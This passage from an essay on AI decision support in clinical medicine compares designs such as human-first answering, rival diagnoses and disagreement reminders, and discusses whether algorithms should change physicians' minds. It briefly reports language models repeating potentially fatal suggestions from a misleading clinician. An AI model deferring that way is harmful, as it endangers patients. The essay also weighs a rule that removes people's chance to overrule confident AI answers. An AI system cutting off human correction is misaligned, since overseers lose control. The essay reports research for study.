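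Other designs respond to the user's own answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) used an exercise-recommendation task to test explanations of why the AI's choice differs from the one the user made or was likely to make. Dimitri (2026), in *Dialogical AI for cognitive bias mitigation in medical diagnosis*, built a prototype in which an LLM takes on roles such as a "Socratic Guide" that asks probing questions, to counter passive confirmation of the physician's hypothesis.

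No arrangement seems to be best for every type of test. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues) compared several. An unconventional one called "displacement" did best for MRI scans (87% accuracy), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), while the traditional arrangement did best for electrocardiograms (82%). The choice of arrangement can matter more than the clinician's ability. In *Process over Skill* (Cabitza, 2026), some less proficient clinicians with a better procedure outperformed more proficient ones.

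### The case for changing physicians' minds

All these designs treat the physician's disagreement as worth protecting. By contrast, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that accurate advice is not enough, and that algorithms "must effectively change physicians' minds when they are incorrect". In their view, an algorithm that outperforms physicians must sometimes contradict them, and it can help on those occasions, but physicians don't know what to do with a prediction that conflicts with their beliefs.

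The two reliance measures introduced earlier make the argument precise. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which only the AI is right and $c$ the share in which only the clinician is right. If she leaves agreements alone, the AI changes her accuracy by

$$a \times \text{RAIR} - c \times (1 - \text{RSR})$$

In the earlier example of a 90% accurate AI and a 75% accurate clinician, $a$ is 22.5% and $c$ is 7.5%. A clinician who never changes her mind has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, so she gains nothing from the more accurate AI. Raising RAIR by 10 percentage points adds 2.25 points of accuracy, three times the 0.75 points gained from the same increase in RSR. Persuading clinicians to change wrong decisions therefore matters more than helping them keep correct ones, unless giving up a correct decision does more than three times as much harm as sticking to a wrong one, or the AI is less accurate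 than the clinician.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people visual puzzles with an AI's answers and a probability for each option. The AI was right 60% of the time. Participants scored 60.5% and gave the correct answer in 37.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers then used these results to calculate what would have happened if a computer had accepted the AI's answer whenever its leading option was well ahead of the next, and used the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have raised accuracy to 69.5% by taking away people's chance to object when the AI's confidence was high, but people would have corrected only 31.2% of the AI's errors. The rule still needs to be tested directly.

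Pozzi and colleagues doubt that a disagreement should always end with one side winning. In their example of the small lung clot, the patient tells Dr. Parker that earlier bad experiences have left her worried about blood thinners, information the software may never receive. Even with the same facts, the physician and the software may weigh a history of bleeding differently. The software's advice may also guard against the clot while Dr. Parker's guards against a haemorrhage. An algorithm that simply persuaded Dr. Parker would settle the question without anyone noticing that it was partly about which risk the patient would rather take.

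They think the response to a disagreement should depend on its source, and might be to adjust a dose or refer the patient to a different specialist. They accept that overruling a machine can be disastrous, and cite a British theme park accident in which five people were seriously injured after staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system. But they oppose any standard procedure for resolving disagreements, because the sources vary too much. Marwaha and colleagues, by contrast, see structured procedures as a promising solution.

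Marwaha and colleagues have the stronger argument when the question is factual, such as whether a bone is broken, and the physician has no information that the algorithm lacks. Pozzi and colleagues' argument is stronger for choices of treatment, where a second look may uncover a missing fact or a patient's preference. A hospital could apply this distinction without dictating the outcome by asking a physician who disagrees what information she has that the system lacks. Adam Hart could have answered "a dialysis catheter". A physician with no answer would have a reason to reconsider. But most physicians could probably think of something to write, so the hospital would need to check whether the facts they named led to better decisions.

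### What the extra steps cost

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the human-first group took 688 seconds per case and the AI-first group took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six human-first physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. At 20 patients a day, that would add about half an hour. The trial did not time physicians working without AI, so it can't show whether either order saves time overall. In an earlier trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

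An extra step could defeat its purpose if clinicians get no extra time for it, since the pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues seemed to anchor more strongly on the AI's number under a countdown. Some safeguards use computing time rather than clinicians' time. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This removed 83.5% of the potentially fatal suggestions that models had repeated from a misleading clinician, but it also discarded about a fifth of an expert's helpful suggestions.

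A reminder that appears when the physician and the algorithm disagree takes the physician's time only when there is something to resolve. Physicians who received it reported less mental effort than the control group. A second human opinion is the most demanding safeguard, because it takes a colleague's time and delays treatment.

| Design | Challenge it protects | Evidence | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
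| Physician answers before seeing the AI | Keeping her own diagnosis | No gain in accuracy over AI-first for Everett and colleagues; closer agreement with the AI for Huang and colleagues | Roughly 1 to 1.5 minutes per case |
| AI answers without seeing the physician's view | A second opinion that can contradict her | Simulations by Lopez and colleagues; no trial with physicians | The AI can't build on good reasoning |
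| Reminder of responsibility at disagreement | Rechecking before deciding | 72% accuracy against 59% in Liu and Wu's small experiment | Interruptions; no help with shared errors |
| Two rival diagnoses | Considering an alternative | 16 specialists tested by Cabitza and colleagues, with no single-recommendation group | Mental effort, especially for less experienced readers |
| Second human opinion | Asking a colleague | Intensive care physicians wanted one more often after unsafe advice | A colleague's time and delayed treatment |
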